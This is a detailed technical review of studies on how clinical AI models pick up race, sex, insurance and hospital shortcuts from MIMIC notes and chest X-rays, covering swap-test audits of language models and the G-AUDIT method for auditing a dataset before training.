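| Examination and care | stick (as in "difficult stick") | reddened, bruising, pale, rash |
| Description of patient or family | difficult, demanding, members (of family) | husband |
| Religion and background | Baptist, Bible | Russian, kosher, Hebrew |

Diagnoses explain only part of the result, since the AUROC was still 0.80 among Boston patients with diabetes and 0.82 among those with hypertension. Skin-related words matter more. Removing the common ones lowered the AUROC in Boston from 0.83 to 0.76. Nurses may miss redness and bruising on darker skin or describe them differently, and the notes alone aren't enough to tell which. The strongest single word in Boston was "mongolian", which almost certainly refers to a birthmark common in babies with darker skin.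 A fifth of the Boston patients were infants, but the AUROC was still 0.81 in the medical intensive-care unit, so birthmarks can't explain the overall result.

Differences in wording are the hardest to interpret. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. Some of those uses were judgements of the patient, but "difficult stick", meaning a vein that is hard to reach with a needle, was also twice as common for Black patients. Notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women, so marriage rates do not explain that difference.

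A model could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, which is good evidence that deleting words does not hide race from a model. The study provides much weaker evidence about why the notes differ, because the researchers sorted the words by hand and measured the separate contribution of only the skin-related words.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten Boston patients from notes with the same terms removed. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They conclude that people reviewing a model could not tell whether it was relying on race. The survey does not fairly compare physicians with the model, because the researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four it had misclassified and two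 for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model did no better than chance on them either.

### A simulated treatment decision

Recovering race from notes does no harm in itself, so Adam and colleagues simulated a biased treatment decision. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults in MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of these patients a made-up condition that called for treatment. The simulated doctors treated eligible Black patients less often than eligible White patients, for example 70% compared with 80%. They then trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the notes, with explicit race terms removed.

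The model's recommendations reproduced about a third of the bias in its training data. A gap of 10 percentage points shrank to 3, and a gap of 30 shrank to just under 10.

This shows that a model can use traces of race to copy a biased decision. The size of the effect is not a good guide to real treatment, because the researchers assigned the condition and the treatment at random apart from race, so nothing else in the notes could help predict treatment. In real records, the model could also learn from clinical reasons for treatment, although those reasons might themselves reflect unequal care.

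### Unequal performance in a model trained on notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) had earlier compared a model's performance between groups. They started with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes without removing race terms. For each of 57 tasks, they then trained a small network on the model's numerical representation of the notes, together with the patient's age and severity scores. One task was to predict death in hospital and the others to identify diagnoses, using billing codes as the correct answers.

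The table counts the tasks with a statistically significant gap in recall or specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly did not flag). For race and insurance, the researchers compared each group with the group that differed from it most, which makes large gaps more likely. The middle column shows how many recall gaps remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

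| Group | Recall gaps (favouring the group) | Recall gaps after correction | Specificity gaps (favouring the group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (8) | 6 | 20 (16) |
| White | 4 (3) | 0 | 12 (2) |
| Black | 5 (1) | 2 | 11 (2) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0) | 7 | 20 (20) |
| Medicare | 33 (28) | 35 | 48 (3) |
| Medicaid | 20 (4) | 19 | 30 (25) |
| Private insurance | 15 (1) | 12 | 40 (39) |

The evidence of a disparity for Black patients is thin, since about three of 57 tests would look significant by chance. Gaps by insurance are far more common, but recall and specificity tend to favour opposite groups. That pattern is what a single threshold produces when one group has higher predicted risks. The model flags more Medicare patients, who are mostly older, so it catches more true cases and also raises more false alarms. The lower recall for Hispanic patients comes with higher specificity and may have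 a similar cause. (The corrected Medicare count exceeds the uncorrected one, which should not happen if both use the same tests, so the counts are approximate.)

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the model completed sentences about patients, but measured this systematically only for gender. Before training on MIMIC notes, SciBERT's completions differed significantly between men and women for two of eight medical topics. After training, they differed significantly for seven, all in favour of male words. This mostly matched the notes, where most of the conditions appear more often for men. But for mental illness, the model favoured male words even though slightly more than half of the patients were women.

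In the study's most striking example, SciBERT completed a sentence about where a violent patient was sent with "hospital" when the patient was White and "prison" when the patient was Black. SciBERT had not yet been trained on MIMIC, so the example is not evidence of what the model learned from the Boston notes.

The attempted fix was *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second network tries to infer a protected attribute from the representation and the main model learns to prevent it. For gender, this reduced the number of recall gaps from 13 to 9, but all 20 specificity gaps remained. A new classifier could still predict gender from the resulting representation with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before. For ethnicity, the number of recall gaps for Black patients rose from five to seven, although five of the seven now favoured them.

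The study does not separate wording, diagnoses and care, and the researchers say so.

### Changing only the stated race or sex

Current language models can answer questions about a note without further training, which makes it possible to test more directly whether they use a patient's race or sex. Researchers change only the stated race or sex in the note and check whether the answer changes.

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested how changing a patient's race or gender in 1,001 MIMIC-IV intensive-care notes affected eight models' predictions of death in hospital and length of stay. The notes included only information available at admission. The average effects were small, but for some models the changes altered up to 23% of predicted categories. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for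 White, Asian and female patients.

These changes are hard to interpret because the models performed poorly at the task. Given the full notes, they chose the correct one of four equally common length-of-stay categories 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. A model this close to chance may switch categories for almost any reason. The newest model, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the two most sensitive to race and gender.

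*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) swapped "Black" and "White" in 120 emergency triage cases from MIMIC-IV and asked five model families how urgently each patient needed care. The swap changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of answers.

Some of these changes are noise, since language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite tests in which clinical models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats with the same input, depending on the model. But noise should favor each race equally often. Across the five families, the Black version of the patient received the more urgent level 462 times and the White version 112 times, so the models clearly used the stated race.

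The average effect was small, at most 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale after teams of models had agreed on a decision. It is unclear whether the effect does harm. The models' accuracy, judged against the triage levels in the records, was about the same for both versions, but moving one patient forward in a crowded department delays another.

Sex may have larger effects. Young and Matthews report that in their earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), swapping gender in MIMIC-IV emergency cases changed the triage level 9.9% to 43.8% of the time, depending on which of five commercial models they used.

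### Null results and newer models

Doctors undertreat pain in Black patients, so pain treatment is a natural place to look for racial bias. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Shows No Racial or Sex Differences in Opioid Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 MIMIC-IV cases, each rewritten for every combination of race and sex. Neither model's opioid recommendations differed by race or sex. The researchers did not measure how much the models' answers varied between repeats, so it is uncertain how small a difference the test could have detected.

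Young and Matthews addressed that weakness by testing 17 models on short written cases that did not come from MIMIC. None of 1,386 comparisons between patient identities remained significant after correction, whether the case stated race or only implied it through a name. Every difference in rated pain was within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and in the smaller of the two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patient ranging from 6% to 93% across models.

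Most of those cases came from Q-Pain, a dataset on which the much older GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated racial and gender groups differently. That is reasonable evidence of improvement on this task, though the prompts also changed, and the improvement does not extend to every task. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* asked two reasoning models to invent patients with each of 18 conditions. At least one racial group's share of the invented patients differed from US statistics by more than 20% for 14 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. These audits also mostly use small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

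Evidence on insurance is scarcer. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues in which stating a patient's race, language or insurance caused no harmful change in priority, while mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history did. Such details occur in ordinary notes, and an audit that swaps only race would miss their effect. (An audit of stigmatising language in notes comes up later.)

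### What the label leaves out

A swap test measures the effect of a race label, but real notes seldom contain one. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race stated in only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries they used. They examined two small Gemma-2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. A single feature predicted whether a patient was Black, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

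The researchers then artificially strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. These figures exaggerate any natural effect, because the researchers chose the strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. It is more informative that none of the written explanations mentioned race, since this means a clinician could not rely on them to reveal its use.

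Adding a stated race to MIMIC-IV summaries had much smaller effects. When the models judged whether patients were at risk of three conditions, replacing "white" with "African-American" shifted the answer enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to between 54% and 62%. Switching off the race-related features barely changed this. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in most tasks, but overcorrected in the cocaine abuse task.

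In the triage teams that Wang and colleagues studied, adding a fairness instruction at the final step, or removing demographic words before it, left the gap unchanged because earlier steps had already turned the stated race into triage levels and test orders. Removing the label before the first step would make the two versions of each case identical, so any system would pass the swap test. But the model would still receive the words from which Adam and colleagues could predict race.

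## Hospital, device and demographic signatures in chest X-rays

Clinical notes can reveal a patient's race through the words staff choose. Chest X-rays also carry information beyond the disease, including traces of the machine that took them, the equipment attached to the patient and the patient's build. A model trained to diagnose disease from X-rays can use any of these to make its predictions.

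### Why films of very sick patients look different

A patient who can stand usually has a chest X-ray in the radiology department, facing the detector, with the beam passing from back to front. Many intensive-care patients are too ill to move, so staff bring a mobile machine to the bed, slide the detector behind the patient's back and take the X-ray from the front. The heart is then farther from the detector, so it looks larger than it would on a standing X-ray.

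*A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* describes 215,381 X-rays from 47,724 intensive-care patients in Aachen, Germany. Technologists took them all from the front with 18 mobile machines, but the patient's position and distance from the machine varied. The hospital replaced conventional film with digital detectors in 2016, a change of equipment comparable to Boston's change of record software in 2008.

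Chest X-rays also show medical devices such as breathing tubes, drips, heart-monitor leads and pacemakers, and some of these strongly suggest the diagnosis. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung) by draining the air through a tube in the chest, so a visible drain usually means that someone has already diagnosed it. A model that relies on the drain may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

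Models may depend on such context more than is apparent from their average scores. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) used MIMIC data to estimate each patient's pre-X-ray probability of having a condition. Models tended to do worse among patients with a high prior probability, and their performance also fell when Wang matched or reweighted patients to break the link between prior context and diagnosis. These results are consistent with models relying on traces of earlier care, but they do not identify which traces.

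MIMIC-CXR includes many chest X-rays taken outside intensive care. According to MIMIC's *CXR Record List*, the team identified everyone who came to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016 and gathered all their chest X-rays from those years, including any from a later intensive-care stay. The intensive-care share can't be determined from this rule, but a count of emergency studies gives an upper limit. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) matched 77,912 studies to an emergency stay, about 34% of the 227,835 in the database. That leaves at most 66% for intensive care, ordinary wards and clinics combined.

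### Training on deliberately skewed films

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested which signals a model would exploit if the training data allowed it. Their main cohort was 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure (a sudden and dangerous shortage of oxygen) at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays to judge the cause of the failure.

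They first trained networks to predict patient attributes from X-rays in the Michigan cohort and two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Attribute | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older (63 or over; 60 in MIMIC-CXR) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
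| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| On Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Some of these predictions may be indirect. Age alone predicted Medicaid status as well as the X-ray did, with an AUROC of 0.70, so the network may have estimated age from the bones and inferred Medicaid status from that.

The researchers then built extremely skewed training sets. In the set skewed by sex, every patient with heart failure was female and every patient without it was male. They compared a network trained on this set with one trained on a similar number of patients without the skew. They tested both networks on the same patients, among whom sex and heart failure were unrelated. The public collections had no heart-failure label, so the task there was to diagnose pneumonia.

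| Films and task | AUROC, unskewed training | AUROC, training skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the network trained on skewed data did hardly better than guessing. It had mostly learned to recognise women. Skewing the data by age, body mass index, race, marital status or insurance also lowered performance, but generally by less.

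Pacemakers were an exception. Networks could detect them almost perfectly, yet skewing the data by pacemaker did no measurable harm. The experiment could easily have missed an effect, though, because only 9% of the Michigan patients had a pacemaker and the test set had only 111 patients.

The researchers varied the signal without changing the patients by blurring the films slightly, using one strength of blur for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. They tried three pairs of strengths, which a network could tell apart with AUROCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. The skew clearly lowered performance for the two easier pairs but not for the hardest. Noise reduction is a routine step in image processing, so two departments with different settings could create a similar signal by accident.

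These experiments show that networks will use such signals and perform worse as a result once the skew disappears. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because most real data are far less skewed. When every woman in the training set has heart failure and no man does, a network can predict the training labels as well from sex as from signs of the disease.

### Retraining only the last layer

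Jabbour and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the shortcut. In the network they used, a large *encoder* turns the film into 1,024 numbers, or features, and a small last layer uses a weighted sum of these to estimate risk. Ordinary training adjusts both parts, so skewed data can shape the features themselves.

Their alternative has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the public X-ray collections.
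2. Train it further to diagnose pneumonia in the Michigan patients, using data without the skew.
3. Freeze the encoder, and train only a new last layer to diagnose heart failure on the skewed data.

Fluid in the lungs helps to diagnose both pneumonia and heart failure, so features learned for pneumonia should be useful for heart failure. With training data skewed by age, using these features raised AUROC from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). This approach beat ordinary training for every attribute tested.

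Part of that gain came from the extra X-rays, since the ordinary network had previously been trained only on everyday photographs. But the method also beat a network that started from the same public X-rays and adjusted every layer on the skewed data. In the tests for age, sex and body mass index, the method's heart-failure predictions tracked the skewed attribute less closely. For the blur that was hardest to detect, a network that started from public X-rays did as well when every layer was adjusted (0.83) as when the encoder was frozen (0.82).

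A hospital can use this method without knowing which attribute is skewed, but it needs a related diagnosis whose labels are free of the same skew. That is hard to confirm for an attribute nobody has thought of. Jabbour and colleagues found that the method still worked when the pneumonia data had a small skew, but most of the benefit disappeared when pneumonia was strongly correlated with an easily detected blur.

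### Adding a second hospital's films

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied a skew that arises naturally when researchers pool X-rays from different hospitals. The same disease is much more common in some of the collections they used than in others. These collections were MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and PadChest, from a hospital in Spain.

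| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |

In a dataset that combines MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, with the NIH films, about 92% of the films with pneumonia are from Boston, compared with 67% of those without. A model can therefore use signs that a film is from Boston to help predict pneumonia, although those signs don't help it distinguish which Boston patients have the disease.

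Compton and colleagues trained networks to diagnose disease, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the hospital from the networks' features. The classifier could separate any pair of hospitals almost perfectly, even if the network had trained on neither. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy for the disease the network was trained to diagnose.

They also trained networks to identify the hospital from small patches cut from the centre of each film. With patches of 128 by 128 pixels, accuracy was 99% in a four-way choice, where guessing would give 25%. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels it was still 73%, and the network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert films from those of the other two collections 99.6% of the time. So small a patch holds little recognisable anatomy, so the signal probably comes from how each collection's images were captured, processed and stored. (A test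 that shuffles the pieces of an image, discussed in the next section, builds on the same idea.)

None of this shows that disease models use the hospital to predict disease. Compton and colleagues cite a study by Badgeley and colleagues in which even an untrained network with random weights tended to group images by scanner.

Their evidence that models use hospital signatures comes from a larger experiment. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they trained one model on the first hospital alone and another on both, then tested both models at both hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups by hospital and disease status, and recorded each model's accuracy in its worst group.

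Adding films from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though that hospital was also used for testing. When the researchers kept the total number of training films constant, the share rose to 51%.

A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should be more accurate for patients who fit the pattern (those with pneumonia in Boston and those without it at the NIH) and less accurate for those who do not. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. Adding a hospital with little disease can also make a model flag fewer patients everywhere, but that alone would not easily produce this result.

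The harm depended on the disease and on the hospital added:

- Adding a hospital where the disease was rarer than at the first one tended to do the most damage.
- Pneumonia models mostly got worse. They were poor to begin with, with a median worst-group accuracy of just 16%.
- Models for an enlarged heart almost always improved. An enlarged heart is easier to see, so those models may have had less need of the hospital.

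Whether this counts as harm depends partly on how performance is measured. Pneumonia was more common in the Boston test films too, so using the hospital as a cue could improve a model's average accuracy at these two hospitals. An earlier study by Zech and colleagues, which Compton and colleagues discuss, found better average performance after pooling two sources. The harm falls on patients who are unusual for their hospital, such as someone with pneumonia where it is rare. It could affect many more patients at a third hospital, or if pneumonia rates changed.

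One way to reduce the harm from pooling two hospitals' films is to balance them, discarding films from one hospital until the disease is equally common at both. In the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, balancing improved on ordinary pooling in 45, but only 33 of those models beat one trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the model worse in 26, probably because it threw away data.

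Balancing can also fail when a model can't identify the hospital with certainty. Suppose a grey haze on a film could mean either fluid in the lungs or the settings of hospital B's scanner. A model that can identify the hospital with certainty can correct for its scanner. Otherwise, its predictions depend on the mix of hospitals in its training data and will be inaccurate wherever the mix differs. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and the features of those models identified the hospital least accurately (93% against 99%).

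Jabbour and colleagues' method of freezing the encoder works only if the last layer cannot easily pick the shortcut out of the frozen features. Because these results show that a linear classifier can identify the hospital almost perfectly, the method may offer little protection when the skew is between hospitals.

### When the outside hospital shares the shortcut

Testing at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied a common study design from early in the pandemic. X-rays of infected patients came from one source (mostly figures in scientific papers) and those of uninfected patients from another (the NIH). On X-rays from Spain, the models lost about half of their predictive performance.

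Some of the performance that survived on the Spanish films may have come from shortcuts that both sources shared, rather than from real signs of disease. In both sources, infected patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the frame. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners of one uninfected patient's film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam came from the front or the back, as well in the Spanish films as in the original ones.

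In intensive care, one obvious candidate for a shared shortcut of this kind is the bedside film. Sicker patients have bedside films in almost every hospital, so a model that recognises them could pass an external validation and still be of little use for choosing among patients on the same ward.

### Race and insurance

The race result in Michigan was weak, but only 9% of those patients were Black. With much more data, Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can predict self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists cannot do. Olsen reports in *Study*, a news article on the work, that differences in disease prevalence between racial groups did not explain the result.

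Chest X-rays carry a weaker signal of insurance type. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether patients had public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) or private insurance. They excluded patients aged 65 and over, almost all of whom qualify for Medicare. They also kept only X-rays labelled as showing no abnormalities or medical devices, which left 36,255 from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

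| Inputs | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, best of three networks | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| X-ray, worst of three networks | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| X-ray, White patients only, best network | 0.70 | 0.65 |

A network trained on randomly shuffled insurance labels scored about 0.50, which is chance level. The best model given only age, sex and race reached 0.59. Chen and colleagues conclude that the networks detect something beyond demographics, perhaps the effects of stress, nutrition and poor access to care on the body.

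The signal was spread across the image. The network used in this test had an AUROC of 0.67 on whole images. When the researchers divided each image into nine squares and blanked out one square, AUROC fell by at most 0.02. When they kept only one square, AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.64, and the upper and middle parts of the chest were the most informative.

The physiological explanation is possible, but the study does not rule out simpler ones. The demographic models apparently used three broad age bands, the widest running from 1 to 39, whereas an X-ray can reveal age much more precisely. Jabbour and colleagues found that age accounted for a similar result. Testing White patients separately removes the influence of race but not of age. Many people under 65 have Medicare because of a disability, and an X-ray can count as normal while still showing signs of a long illness.

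Equipment could also contribute to the signal. Chen and colleagues argue against this because the signal was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital. But a single hospital has many X-ray machines, and patients with different insurance may be imaged on different ones. The study also pooled films taken from the front and from the back. A useful next step would be to compare films of the same type from the same machine.

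As the researchers acknowledge, they did not show that models trained to diagnose disease use this signal.

### Does encoding race or age make a model less fair?

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined whether disease models that encode more demographic information also have larger gaps in error rates between demographic groups. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, and tested them on other films from that dataset and on five outside collections: CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, VinDr and SIIM.

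The models predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax or a normal film. The researchers froze each model's features and trained a simple classifier on them to predict the patient's age group, race, sex, or race and sex together. The classifier's AUROC measured how strongly the model encoded the attribute.

The *fairness gap* here is the difference between two groups in how often the model wrongly cleared a sick patient. For the disease labels, that rate is the share of cases the model missed. For the "normal film" label, it is the share of abnormal films the model called normal. The paired groups were patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, Black and White patients, women and men, and Black women and White men.

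Some gaps were large, up to 30 percentage points between the age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The table shows the correlations that the study highlights. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal film | Age | 0.82 |
| Normal film | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
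| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts. It is suggestive, but a correlation across models cannot settle the matter, since some training settings might increase both the encoding and the gap. (Shortcut testing, discussed later, varies the encoding on purpose.)

Error rates can also differ between age groups without any shortcut. If an enlarged heart is more common in old people, a single threshold will miss a larger share of the young people who have one, as with the Medicare results in the study of clinical notes. Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, and Yang and colleagues agree that removing every trace of a demographic attribute is not always right.

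### What the fix did in Boston

The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Two gave more weight to small or badly served groups. Two were adversarial methods, like the one tried on clinical notes. The fifth averaged the model's weights over training, which is meant to make models more robust in general.

Several of these worked well on Boston films. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups. The better alternatives nearly closed that gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

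Models with smaller fairness gaps, however, had larger differences in calibration between groups for the "normal film" label, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race together to −0.85 for age. Some conflict is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group, because an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally accurate risk estimates across groups. Fairer models for this label also had lower average precision, meaning that a larger share of the patients they flagged were flagged wrongly.

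### Why the fix did not hold elsewhere

Models' AUROC in Boston predicted their AUROC in the outside collections well for every combination of label and attribute, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair outside it. In another 3, the correlation was positive but below 0.5.

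The correlations varied widely. The correlation for fluid around the lungs and age was 0.98, so a fix made in Boston would probably have worked at other hospitals too. For pneumothorax and the comparison of Black women with White men, it was −0.50. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so all the results involving race come from a single outside hospital.

A little arithmetic explains how a fair model can become unfair:

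gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate)

Correcting a model on data from its training hospital shrinks only the first term. In one of the study's examples, a model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset to recognise normal films had almost no gap between women and men on Stanford films (−0.1 points). On Boston films, the share of abnormal films that it called normal rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. This left women about 3 points worse off than men, which no one could have predicted from the Stanford data.

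Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to choose a model when a developer has data only from the training source. They excluded every model whose AUROC was clearly below that of the best ordinarily trained model, and compared eight rules for selecting among the rest across 42 combinations of external dataset, label and demographic attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps on external data, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on data from the training source. One of the adversarial methods did best among the training methods.

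This is reasonable advice for a developer with no outside data, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study reports a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰ for the main comparison, far smaller than its test could produce from 42 results. The calculation probably treated repeated resamples of the same results as new evidence. The 42 combinations also overlap, since they reuse the same outside X-rays for different labels and attributes.

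A model that encodes little demographic information is not guaranteed to be equally accurate across groups at a particular hospital either. Even a model that encodes nothing about sex could become less accurate for women at a new hospital, for instance if that hospital positions them differently for the X-ray. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's errors by group after they start using it, whatever the developer found on its own data.

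## Auditing a dataset before a model is trained

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding potential shortcuts in a dataset before a model is trained. Most of the studies so far trained a model first and then looked for shortcuts in it. G-AUDIT ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as a patient's age, the hospital, or whether a temperature is missing, by the risk that a future model will use them as shortcuts. The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the journal npj Digital Medicine has published the study.

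G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much information the attribute carries about the outcome, and *detectability* is how well a model can infer the attribute from its inputs. A shortcut requires both. For example, a hospital's high death rate helps a model only if the model can infer from its inputs which patients were treated there.

### Calculating utility

Utility is the *mutual information* between the attribute *A* and the outcome *Y*:

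utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome *Y*, measured in bits. For an outcome with probability *p*, H(*Y*) equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(*Y*|*A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 intensive-care stays end in death. Temperature is missing in 100 stays, and 40 of those patients die.

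| Stays | Number | Deaths | Death rate | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.469 |
| Temperature missing | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.971 |
| Temperature recorded | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 0.353 |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.353, or 0.415 bits. The utility is therefore 0.469 − 0.415 = 0.054 bits, about 11% of the original uncertainty.

Even an irrelevant attribute looks slightly informative in a limited sample, especially if it has many categories. By a standard approximation, an irrelevant yes/no attribute would have an average utility of 0.0007 bits in these 1,000 stays, and one with 50 categories about 0.035 bits. G-AUDIT corrects for this and rescales the result so that an attribute identical to the outcome has a utility of 1.

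### Calculating detectability

To measure detectability, the researchers split the dataset into parts and train a helper model on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the inputs. They use the helper to predict the attribute for each record in the remaining part, and repeat this with each part held out in turn. Detectability is the mutual information between the predictions and the true attribute, with the same correction for chance.

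The outcome can distort the detectability score. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a helper could often predict the hospital from an X-ray by detecting pneumonia, even if the image held no trace of the hospital's equipment. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate helpers for patients with and without the disease when the illness affects the inputs, as it does in medical images. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version for images only, showed that detectability is hard to interpret without this step when utility is high.

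Separate helpers would cause a different error when the inputs influence the outcome, as vital signs do with death. Suppose patients die only from a severe injury or a severe infection, and the two are unrelated. Among the patients who died, anyone without a severe injury must have had a severe infection. A helper trained only on patients who died could therefore infer one condition from the other, although the two aren't linked among patients in general. Statisticians call an outcome with two such causes a *collider*. When the inputs influence the outcome, G-AUDIT trains one helper on all patients.

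Intensive-care records do not always fit either case. Vital signs help determine who dies, but staff may also skip taking a temperature because a patient is already dying. Running the audit both ways would show whether the choice changes the result.

### Estimating the worst case with a planted attribute

The two scores rank attributes within a dataset, but they do not show how much performance is at risk. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that by planting an artificial attribute:

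1. They create a yes/no marker that matches the outcome in every record, then flip it in randomly chosen records to reduce its utility to the desired level.
2. They add the marker to the inputs in a form that a model can easily detect, such as an extra column in a table or a watermark on an image.
3. They train a model on these data and test it on patients for whom the marker is as reliable as it was in training.
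4. They test the model again on patients for whom the marker is always wrong.

The difference between the two test results is the estimated worst-case loss for a real attribute with the same utility.

In the invented example, a marker that matched the outcome in about 72% of stays would have the same utility in bits as the missing temperature. The worst-case test would then correspond to a hospital that records a temperature for every patient who dies and for none who survives. No hospital does this, so the result is a stress test rather than a forecast. However, the method plants only one marker, and moving a model between real hospitals could disrupt several shortcuts at once.

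### Results for MIMIC-III

Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 MIMIC-III patient records with 40 features, for predicting death using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The candidate shortcuts were 11 ethnicity categories, 5 types of insurance, 12 treatments and 12 markers for missing values.

Many of the most detectable attributes were missing-value markers. The dataset stored a missing temperature as a negative number, for example, which a model can easily distinguish from a real temperature. When an attribute has its own column or placeholder, high detectability is almost guaranteed, so the ranking depends mostly on utility. Detectability is more useful for attributes that are hidden in the inputs, such as the make of a scanner.

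The planted-attribute test gave worst-case losses of up to 0.2 AUROC, assuming the attribute was fully detectable. In the external validations that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. Those studies covered other models and tasks, but the difference suggests that real changes of hospital usually reduce AUROC much less than the worst case.

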